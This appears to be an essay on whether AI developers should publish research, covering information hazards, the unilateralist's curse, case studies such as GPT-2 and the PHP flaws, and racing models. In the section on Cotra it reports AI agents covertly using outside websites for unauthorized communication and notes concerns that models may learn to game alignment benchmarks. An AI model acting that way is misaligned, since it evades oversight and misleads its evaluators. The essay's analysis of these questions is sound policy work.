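In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out where the gains in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from. They ran experiments on small models, extrapolated to the scale of 2023 and added estimates from other studies. In total, they could account for a gain of about 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, two changes made up 88% of it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave a gain of about 352 times. Chinchilla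 scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, gave about 3.7 times.

Researchers at Google published the transformer and researchers at DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule, so every other developer got both for free. But because much of this "public" research came from private companies, it is harder to say whom developers owe for it. On this reasoning, OpenAI may owe the most to a competitor.

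The idea that discoverers owe something to the public is old. Merton connected it to Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants. He also cited the French scientist Réaumur, whom some criticised for publishing steelmaking secrets. Réaumur asked whether our discoveries are so completely ours that the public has no right to them.

However, using common knowledge doesn't ordinarily create a duty to disclose. An engineer who learned calculus from library books may keep a design private. Merton himself quoted an 1897 American court ruling that someone who makes an invention "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public", as an example of the opposing view. Knowledge is also non-rival, so a developer that reads a paper has nothing to replace, unlike someone who takes fish from a shared lake.

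Text written by the public is a harder case. Foster mentions critics who object to AI companies' appropriation of shared software and data. A writer may lose readers to a model trained on their work, and the developer may then owe the writer money. But it isn't obvious why that debt should oblige the developer to tell everyone how its models work.

A better version of the argument appeals to reciprocity. Open science survives because enough people contribute to it, and a developer that reads other people's papers and publishes none of its own is free riding. Philosophers call the duty not to free ride a duty of fair play. The usual objection, that you can't be obligated by receiving something you never asked for, hardly applies to developers, because they went looking for the papers. But fair play requires only a fair share, which a company can probably contribute by publishing some of its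 work. It also requires less of a company whose rivals have stopped contributing.

The duty to publish is much clearer if a developer took public money on the understanding that it would publish, or if it promised to publish, as OpenAI did in its Charter. In those cases the payment or the promise creates the duty, and the argument about origins adds little.

This is probably the weakest of the five arguments. It also implies that developers should publish capability findings, because most of what they learned from one another's papers was how to build more capable models. The safety case for publishing is weakest for those findings.

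### Shared knowledge and shared standards

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, one of the organisations that OpenAI has let evaluate it from inside. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers the risk that people lose control of AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To keep this risk acceptably low, the world will probably need shared technical standards that apply to every developer.
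2. Nobody can write good standards without knowing how large the risk is now, what developers do about it and how well that works.
3. Publishing the evidence is the best way to spread this knowledge.
4. So developers and outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence as they can.

Cotra thinks the current enthusiasm for auditors who would verify AI companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are mostly too vague to verify. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks. But outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model better behaved or only taught it to do well on the benchmark, so auditors would need better evidence before they could check the companies' claims.

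People who think the risk is too small to need common standards should also want the evidence, since they can't currently show that they are right.

According to Cotra, people have tried to exchange evidence privately between developers and found it very difficult, because sharing details with a competitor is socially and legally awkward. Companies therefore learn about one another's work mainly from publications. Cotra often talks to researchers who study rivals' reports to find out how those companies train and monitor their models. These researchers would learn more if the reports went into practical detail, because a developer needs enough detail to try a method on its own systems and see whether it works there.

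Private exchange would also leave out everyone who doesn't work for a developer. Outside scientists would suffer from losing control of AI like anyone else, but they gain much less than company employees do from moving fast. Cotra expects that standards would balance safety and speed differently if these scientists helped write them.

The wiki incident shows some of what outsiders can add. Two days after Nolan's article, Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* cited six sets of independent investigators who had found the agents on more than ten other websites. Volunteers were already searching too. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a group called Swarmchasers that says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class.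 Most of these finds are small, and many remain unconfirmed. The volunteers could read what the agents had posted but usually couldn't tell which company was running them. Outsiders found much more than OpenAI had acknowledged, but they needed the companies' records to complete the investigation.

Cotra also favors publication because it lets readers judge the evaluators. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Nolan reports that the company limited the review to roughly the week of the breach and gave the investigators only a few days in its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said that such groups depend on the company for future access and have to consider how much scrutiny they can apply without losing it. Published evidence makes it easier to notice when an evaluator has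 been too lenient with a company. To Cotra's credit, this check would apply to METR as well. However, publication can't reveal anything that the company kept outside the review.

Cotra concedes that trade secrets and limited staff make it harder to release findings freely. METR published a description of its methods for the Hugging Face investigation but not its prompts or code.

 

Evaluators have secrets too, such as their test questions, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements for outside testing protect these secrets poorly.

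These obstacles limit how much anyone can publish, but they affect some benefits more than others. The practical details a competitor would need to copy a monitoring method are also the ones a developer is most likely to regard as trade secrets, but readers who want to judge an evaluator can often do without them. Writing reports also takes time away from making models safer, because the same people often do both. That is a reason to publish rough evidence quickly rather than polished papers late.

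The argument supports publishing evidence about risk and the safety methods that developers use in practice. It gives little support to publishing capability findings, since people who write safety standards need to know whether a monitoring system works, not how to train a stronger model. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, looks favourably on opening nearly all AI research, but as part of a proposed agreement between the United States and China.

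### Who gains power from open findings

Supporters of openness often also argue that it stops power from concentrating in a few companies. The evidence for this is mixed, because a reader needs computing power to turn most capability findings into a better model.

In the data Mertens and colleagues studied, the training compute of the best models grew almost 5,000-fold, while techniques shared across the field made training only 7.5 times more efficient. A developer with a small budget could have read every paper and still fallen far behind. The researchers conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

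Published techniques can even widen the gap between developers with more compute and those with less. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over an older design grew with scale. The older design needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. The developers with the most compute therefore gained the most from the transformer, even though anyone could use it.

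That pattern may not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found techniques that favour large scale because they were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, or an AI system had to improve itself with a fixed amount, research might shift to methods that make better use of small training runs.

Whether small developers can ever catch up depends partly on how one measures performance, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show. They compare a developer that spends a constant amount on training with a frontier developer whose spending grows exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and shared methods, so the effective compute of both grows, but the frontier developer's grows faster. The small developer eventually catches up if

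P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t increases

where P is performance at a given amount of effective compute, C₀ is the starting amount, t is the number of years, and a and b are the yearly growth factors of the small and the frontier developer. Fogelson and colleagues prove that this holds for every measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, as long as more compute never lowers performance. On many measures without a limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap never closes.

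Suppose the small developer's effective compute doubles every year and the frontier developer's quadruples, with both starting at 1. Suppose also that a model's error rate is 1 divided by the square root of its compute. After two years, the small developer's model gets 50% of answers right and the frontier model 75%, a gap of 25 points. After ten years, they get 96.9% and 99.9%, so the gap has shrunk to 3 points, but the small developer's model makes 32 times as many errors as the frontier model, up from twice as many. The two are nearly equal for help with homework, but on a task that takes a thousand correct steps in a row, the frontier model would succeed more than a third of the time and the small developer's model almost never would.

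The small developer gets this far only because it can use the shared methods. If frontier developers kept their methods secret, *a* would be smaller and catching up would take longer, even on a percentage score. Openness therefore helps small developers, though on some tasks it won't bring them level with frontier developers.

Experience with released models is not encouraging either. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research that found closed models accounted for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, even though open models cost far less to deploy. It concludes that openness alone doesn't distribute power, because computing resources, data and expertise create hierarchies of their own. Foster is a little more hopeful and thinks openness may let some firms catch up in the longer term by learning from the technology.

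Publishing evidence about risk gives people outside AI companies more power to influence them. Legislators, journalists and trade unions can use a test result to put pressure on a developer, and if the public knows how far ahead a company's unreleased models are, it can object before the company uses them. People can use findings about jobs and wages in the same way. By contrast, publishing a capability finding would mostly move power from one company to a few others that also have enormous data centres.

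## The objection from misuse

Some of the people who gain power from an open finding will want to do harm with it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the usual term for this danger, "information hazard", which means a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or help someone cause it.

Bostrom uses the term "data hazard" for information that is dangerous because it is specific, like a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. He calls it an "idea hazard" when the bare idea is enough. A capable team that knows somebody has built such a weapon knows that it can be done, and can work out the details itself. Even discussing public facts can be risky, because an attacker has many plans to choose from and a defender who lists the worst weaknesses shortens the search. This is an "attention hazard", and evidence about risk can create one. A report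 that a model gave real help with a weapons task may contain no recipe, but an attacker can learn from it which model to try.

Hiding information can backfire, because an attempt to conceal an idea suggests it is valuable. In the 1980s the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, and made it a bestseller. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, since the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms. He also warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests. He didn't try to estimate how common or serious the hazards are, so his categories help a developer notice a danger but not decide whether to publish.

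### Attackers and defenders

The same publication can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to stop them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) suggests deciding whether to publish by asking which group the publication would help more.

Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another, or if they can't use it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a laboratory, money and years of training. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the finding but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

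Who becomes able to misuse research depends on what the researcher releases. A new insight helps highly skilled people who had nearly found it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could have written it from the paper. Model weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

Defenders also gain little from findings they already know or can't use. Otherwise, their benefit depends on how many more people will look for a defence once they hear of the danger, whether a good defence exists, and how quickly and cheaply it can spread. A company can fix its own website in an afternoon, but replacing the locks on every building in a city would take years.

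Knowledge meant for one side can also help the other. A published method for detecting AI-written text shows forgers what to avoid. But not all knowledge is useful to both sides, since a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a bomb shelter.

Suppose attackers attempt some kind of fraud 100 times a month and succeed 10% of the time, causing 10 harms. Someone then publishes a finding that triples the number of attempts to 300. If the finding also leads to defences that cut the success rate by 80%, to 2%, harms fall to 6 a month. If the defences cut it by only 20%, to 8%, harms rise to 24. Publication leaves the number of harms unchanged when the defences cut the success rate by two thirds.

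If attackers act on the finding immediately but the good defence takes time to build, there are 30 harms a month until it is ready, 20 more than before. Afterwards there are 4 fewer than before, so each month of delay takes five months to make up. If only half the targets adopt the defence and attackers choose targets at random, the average success rate falls to 6%, and there are 18 harms a month. Attackers who can tell which targets are unprotected would succeed more often.

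The framework deliberately covers only intentional misuse. It leaves out the other benefits of science, so a finding that fails the test might still be worth publishing for its benefits to medicine or the economy. It also leaves out how publication affects racing between developers.

### Why software security may be a poor guide

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker privately, wait for a fix (a "patch") and then publish. Shevlane and Dafoe think this often works well. A programmer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy offers little protection.

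In other fields, weaknesses are harder to fix than in software. There is still no vaccine against HIV, so there may be no good defence against some new viruses either. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. He conceded that the only simple and complete remedy was to stop using such systems. He had followed the customs of computer security, where flaws are easy to fix, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

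Shevlane and Dafoe worry that AI researchers have made the same mistake. Much AI misuse exploits ordinary social habits rather than errors in code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. A warning to trust voices less would protect some people, but it would also make them doubt genuine calls.

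Automatic detection helps only partly, because attackers can train their systems to evade it. Researchers built a model called Grover to study machine-written fake news, and found that filtering its articles through a detector left a set that was harder to detect. Detecting a fake voice might also require someone to monitor private telephone calls.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They recognise an exception where the defenders are large technology companies, which may be the most likely to make the discovery.

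Six years later, their argument seems right about fake voices but less so about many safety findings. If a researcher finds a way round the safeguards of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once. If the developer has released the weights, nobody can force a repair on the copies, so the finding is more dangerous to publish.

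AI assistants also let less skilled people use technical papers, because they can explain a paper and write the missing code. A publication that was safe because few attackers could apply it may therefore not stay safe. Defenders get the same help, but they still have to distribute whatever they build.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Even software flaws can become dangerous in this way. PHP, a programming language, runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers noticed several PHP bugs in 2024 but left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, showed that attackers could. The team told the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, and they prepared to release fixes before the details became public.

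Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reports that the PHP flaws leaked a day before the planned disclosure. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026), the leak turned a routine update into an emergency, and some organisations shut down their websites as a precaution.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attack to 17 October, four days before the patches, so somebody knew of the flaws even before the public leak. The attackers may have found the flaws independently or heard about them from someone who had been told in confidence. In either case, keeping the flaws secret for longer would not have kept the knowledge from them.

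Attempts to exploit the flaws became widespread soon after the patches were released, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day trying to find out whether they used PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had worked. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, an excellent defence existed but was slow to spread.

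Accounts of the damage differ. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) appeared under a headline that said the attack "ravages servers", while Whittaker wrote that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Whittaker's account seems more likely, since Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, six weeks after the patches, whether the industry had overreacted. But a mild outcome doesn't prove the alarm was unnecessary, because the alarm is one reason people installed the patches.

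On the whole, the case supports warning defenders before everyone else. It is also a reason not to assume that a harmless finding will stay harmless, since people became better able to use the bugs of 2024 even though the bugs hadn't changed.

### GPT-2 and the "misplaced worry"

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but held back the full model, the training code and the data. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, spam and abuse, or to impersonate others. It quoted its Charter's forecast that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and said the decision might be an early example.

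OpenAI expected other researchers to reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the risks. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that this "staged release" was meant to allow time between releases to study risks and benefits.

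Critics objected for different reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that partial secrecy was futile. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often wait only about a month. Oren Etzioni, who ran an institute that staged the release of Grover, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

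By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Its partners at Cornell University had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

The detector that OpenAI released with the full GPT-2 model recognised about 95% of the model's text, which OpenAI said wasn't accurate enough to use alone. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the human-written ones. It would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so about five out of six flagged articles would be human-written. OpenAI also acknowledged that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

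When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though it conceded that it couldn't know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but not that any had done so.

In April 2026, Altman called the fear of releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry". He added that this worry had led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adjust to each. He is probably right about GPT-2. Other groups could build it, its longer texts often went wrong, and its release caused no known disaster. But its successors made spam and fake articles much cheaper to produce, so OpenAI's mistake seems to have been more about which model to fear than about what kind of harm to expect.

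The harmless outcome doesn't settle whether the delay was a mistake, just as a household that buys fire insurance and has no fire hasn't necessarily wasted its money. Outside researchers went up to nine months without the full model, while OpenAI gained some evidence and experience. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had to create them.

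The case is a less useful guide to publishing findings, because OpenAI withheld mainly the model and published the method in its paper. Staged release also depends on security. In 2022, Stability AI offered online access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Bird flu and biological data

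Biologists faced a harder decision in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had separately made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions of two flu papers without the details that would let someone repeat the work. In January 2012 leading flu researchers paused such experiments for about a year. The board considered revised versions of both papers in March and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that spring and summer.

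Supporters of publication argued that the details would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents pointed out that such monitoring was patchy and that making enough vaccine takes months. No workable system existed for giving the details only to the scientists who needed them, so in practice they could either be published for everyone or withheld from almost everyone.

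Under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the low number of capable attackers was a reason to publish, while the weak defences and the size of the possible harm were reasons not to. The dispute itself was an attention hazard, because newspaper readers around the world learned from it which experiments the experts feared most. No known attack has followed, but that is weak evidence about the risk of an event that would be extremely rare and could kill millions.

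AI has reopened the question, because a model trained on biological data might help someone without a flu researcher's skill. Some biosecurity researchers now propose restricting access to the small share of new data that would most help a model design a dangerous pathogen, and leaving the rest open. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, accepted part of this reasoning in 2025 when they left the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data.

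Restrictions can't recover what is already public. Bostrom noted in 2011 that anyone could obtain the genomes of smallpox, Ebola and the 1918 flu. Vaccine designers may also need the restricted data, so restricting it would do some harm. Still, the case for secrecy is stronger for this data than it was for GPT-2, because the worst outcome is much worse and a defence takes much longer to reach people.

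### The unilateralist's curse

In the bird flu dispute, one board advised two journals. Often there is no such board, and anyone who has a finding can release it. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* believed that such secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced the mechanism together and published it.

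*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to illustrate a general problem. Suppose several people who all want what is best can each take some action that would affect everyone. Each estimates the value of the action with some random error. If each follows their own judgment, the most optimistic person decides for all. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly wrong.

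If each of n developers independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful finding to be safe, the probability that at least one publishes it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten developers each have a 5% chance of mistakenly releasing a harmful finding, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is about 40%.

A careful developer can allow for this without talking to anyone. It should ask what it would believe if it were the only one in favour of publishing, since its decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, where errors are typically of size 1, someone deciding alone should act if the estimated benefit is above 0. With two people, each should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

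The developers could also vote on whether to release a finding. If their errors were independent, a majority of the ten would wrongly approve a harmful finding only about three times in a million. But developers read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so their errors are partly shared. This makes a vote less reliable than it would be with independent errors, but it also means the original 40% is too high.

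Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, for instance by following existing rules, holding a vote or imagining how a vote would go. They cite American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause recombinant DNA research until they could settle safety guidelines together, which they did at a conference the following year.

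Commercial interest already discourages AI developers from publishing some risky findings. A developer that profits from keeping a training method secret is unlikely to publish it, even if it overestimates the method's safety. The unilateralist's curse is more serious for findings with no commercial value and for secrets that many individuals know. If 200 people know about a flaw and each has a 0.5% chance of revealing it before the patch is ready, there is a 63% chance that somebody will.

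#### The opposite error

Requiring everyone's approval can suppress useful findings by the same arithmetic. If ten people must all approve a paper and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, they will block about 40% of harmless papers. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A company that adds reviewers to its publication process, as DeepMind's scientists say theirs did, should expect to publish fewer dangerous papers and fewer good ones.

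Conformity can also silence people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might properly include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know. They add that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones.

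*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, argues that acting alone usually does more good than harm. It observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting, and it is reasonable to suspect the same motive when a developer invokes it. An employee who reveals that a company hid a dangerous test result is acting alone against the judgment of colleagues, but those colleagues have an interest in silence, whereas in the model everyone cares only about the common good. The principle of conformity therefore gives a much better reason to withhold the details of a pathogen than to withhold evidence of a company's failures.

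### If others will find it anyway

A developer might reply that secrecy is pointless because somebody else will soon make the same discovery. Some historical cases support this. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction. He told nobody at first, though he correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. The two bird flu teams also reached their results at nearly the same time.

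AI may be making such coincidences more common. In October 2026, two companies with similar AI, OpenAI and Anthropic, each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that had been open for about 25 years. It held that every method of solving a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponentially long in the worst case. OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, notes that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model can't have copied the algorithm from the published proof.

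Suppose each group with such AI has a 10% chance per month of making a given discovery. The chance that nobody has made it after six months is 53% with one such group and 4% with five.

But a group that rediscovers a result may not publish it. OpenAI and Anthropic both had good reason to announce a famous theorem, but they might both have kept quiet about a dangerous result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should not publish on the grounds that someone else soon will. If five groups each publish because they expect the other four to, they bring about the publication they predicted. Each should instead ask which decision it would want the whole field to make. This is a good answer when the other groups are cautious too, but it doesn't help against attackers who make the discovery themselves.

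The theorem is also unusually easy to reproduce. Everyone knew the question, and answering it took only reasoning and computing power. A biological result may need a laboratory and months of experiments, and outsiders can't rediscover a developer's records of an incident on its own servers. Even if two of the world's richest AI companies can make the same discovery, a criminal group may not be able to. Secrecy might last until attackers can get equally good AI.

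How much that delay is worth depends on what defenders do with it. Suppose attackers will rediscover a finding after three months, and defenders, if nobody tells them, will learn of it only when the attacks begin. The table shows how long attackers would have the finding before a defence was ready:

| What the developer does | If a defence takes 2 months | If a defence takes 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
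| Publishes at once | 2 months | 24 months |
| Tells nobody | 2 months | 24 months |
| Tells only the defenders | None | 21 months |

Suppose attackers would make a dangerous discovery on their own three months after researchers do. Telling nobody delays the danger by three months but doesn't shorten it, because the defenders start late as well. Telling only the defenders removes the danger if they can build a defence in that time, as with a software patch. This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a model with strong hacking abilities. If a defence takes two years, as a new vaccine might, a three-month head start helps only a little. Secrecy then helps much more if it also stops attackers from making the discovery, for example by denying them the data they would need.

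## The objection from competition

Publishing findings could be dangerous even if nobody wanted to misuse them, because it could leave careful developers with too little time for safety. Bostrom set out the best-known version of this argument in 2017:

1. The leading developer is ahead partly because it knows things that its rivals don't.
2. If developers publish their code and science, they all know the same things, and the leader's advantage shrinks.
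3. Some safety measures take time or make an AI system less capable.
4. A developer with a small lead can't take these measures without letting a rival overtake it, and that rival may be less careful.
5. So publishing code and science makes it less likely that the first very advanced AI will be safe.

Suppose the leading developer has a working system and needs six more months to install and test a way of controlling it. Bostrom thinks some of this work may be impossible until the rest of the system is nearly finished. If the developer has a one-year lead, it can do the work and still be six months ahead. But if its lead is only two months, its nearest rival can skip the work and finish four months before the leader's controls are ready.

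Other precautions make a system less useful rather than delaying it. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead could use it and stay ahead while looking for something better. Publication also brings more developers close to the frontier, which makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

Leads are already short, which weakens the argument a little. If the leading American companies are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, few of them could take a six-month precaution without falling behind, whatever they published. Much of a leader's advantage also comes from its compute, which publishing doesn't give away. But a short lead makes each remaining week more valuable. A company with a three-month lead could take a six-week delay like Anthropic's and stay ahead, but a company with a one-month lead could not.

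### What Bostrom would still publish

Bostrom exempted some kinds of openness from this argument. He called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He also welcomed openness about what developers want to achieve and who controls them. Developers have less reason to rush if they expect to benefit from a rival's success, and they can't expect that without knowing what the rival intends.

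He suspected that outsiders would help more with safety than with capability. A developer soon notices if its system doesn't work but can more easily fool itself about whether the system is safe, so it has more to gain from outside criticism on safety.

For code and science, timing matters. Findings published many years before the final stage of the race would have spread by then anyway, so early openness may do little harm. A developer could start out open and become secretive later, a course OpenAI has roughly followed since 2018. Its early openness would then not guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI, and such a guarantee was one of the main reasons to want openness.

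Bostrom was undecided about whether developers should reveal how capable their systems are. Governments and the public could prepare better if they knew, but competitors would also find out, and he cited a model in which this makes the race more dangerous.

### When knowing a rival's strength raises the risk

Bostrom had helped to build that model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, several developers race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking precautions slows a developer down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

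Each developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a developer thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For two developers with e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these results:

| What each developer knows | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
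| Everyone's capability | 42% |

When the developers know everything, the leader can work out how careful it can be and still win. If it is ahead by Δ, it sets its safety level, s, to Δ/e, or chooses complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.25, it sets its safety at 0.25 and has a 75% chance of causing a disaster. If it were any more careful, its rival could win by taking almost no precautions.

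A developer that knows nothing can't fine-tune its safety in this way. If it cuts safety slightly, it becomes slightly more likely to win, but it also adds danger in all the cases where it would have won anyway. With these numbers, the better chance of winning is never worth the added danger.

More information can sometimes reduce the risk. If e and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% when developers know nothing, 78% when they know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's. Knowing nothing is still the safest, but real developers can't choose it. Armstrong and colleagues defended the no-information case in 2013 by pointing out that nobody knew how hard AI would be to build, but today's developers constantly test their own models and can look up their competitors' scores on public benchmarks.

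Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that revealing capabilities in a similar race between states has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that learn they are close have more reason to take risks.

### When hidden progress raises the risk

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, concluded nearly the opposite, that developers find it harder to slow down when they can't see one another's progress. In their model, two developers choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which covers both research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced developer is ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits. They can race at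 full speed or "pace", which means advancing together at speed g without risk.

The outcome depends on how large the risk from racing is compared with the profit. Let α be the rate at which a developer's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's. Let λ be the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as it is under the actual, changing risk. There are three cases:

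- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the developers race. Racing is more profitable even when both do it, so no agreement to pace can last.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its plan alone.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. The danger is so great that slowing down can pay even against a rival that never does.

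With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, for example, the boundaries are at 0.5 and 1.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each developer can see a rival's new capability only when the rival deploys it, after a delay of L months. A developer that secretly returns to full speed gains the equivalent of L × (1 − g) months of full-speed work before anyone notices, and its rival can't undo that gain by racing in response. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the gain is three months. When the risk is moderate, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. When the risk is low, pacing fails even with a very short delay, and when it is high, pacing can survive any delay.

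Developers may therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for instance by giving an evaluator such as METR access. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do this, though for safety reasons rather than to police a slowdown. One weakness of the model is its assumption that AI systems create no risk until a developer deploys them. In 2026, OpenAI's agents caused trouble on other people's websites while the company was still evaluating them.

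Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, had studied a harsher case a few months earlier, in which a developer that stops can never start again. If each developer sees at once when the other stops, both stop in time. If they find out too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

Somewhat better monitoring can also make things worse in this model. Suppose each developer is only moderately confident that its rival is willing to stop at all. If developers learn sooner when a rival has stopped, each loses less by waiting for proof, so each prefers to stop second and the agreement to stop early can break down. If they learn sooner still, the agreement becomes stable again, because a developer that stops can count on a quick response.

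### Why the two groups disagree

The models differ mainly in whether developers can respond to one another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each developer chooses its precautions once. Nobody can reward a careful rival or retaliate against a reckless one, so a developer can use information about the others only to work out how much safety to give up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, developers choose repeatedly, so they can also use the information to catch a rival that breaks a truce.

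The models also differ in what developers learn about each other. In Armstrong's, they learn how capable their rivals are, which nobody can change. In Fudenberg and Koh's, they learn whether a rival has chosen to speed up, and the rival may choose differently if it expects others to find out.

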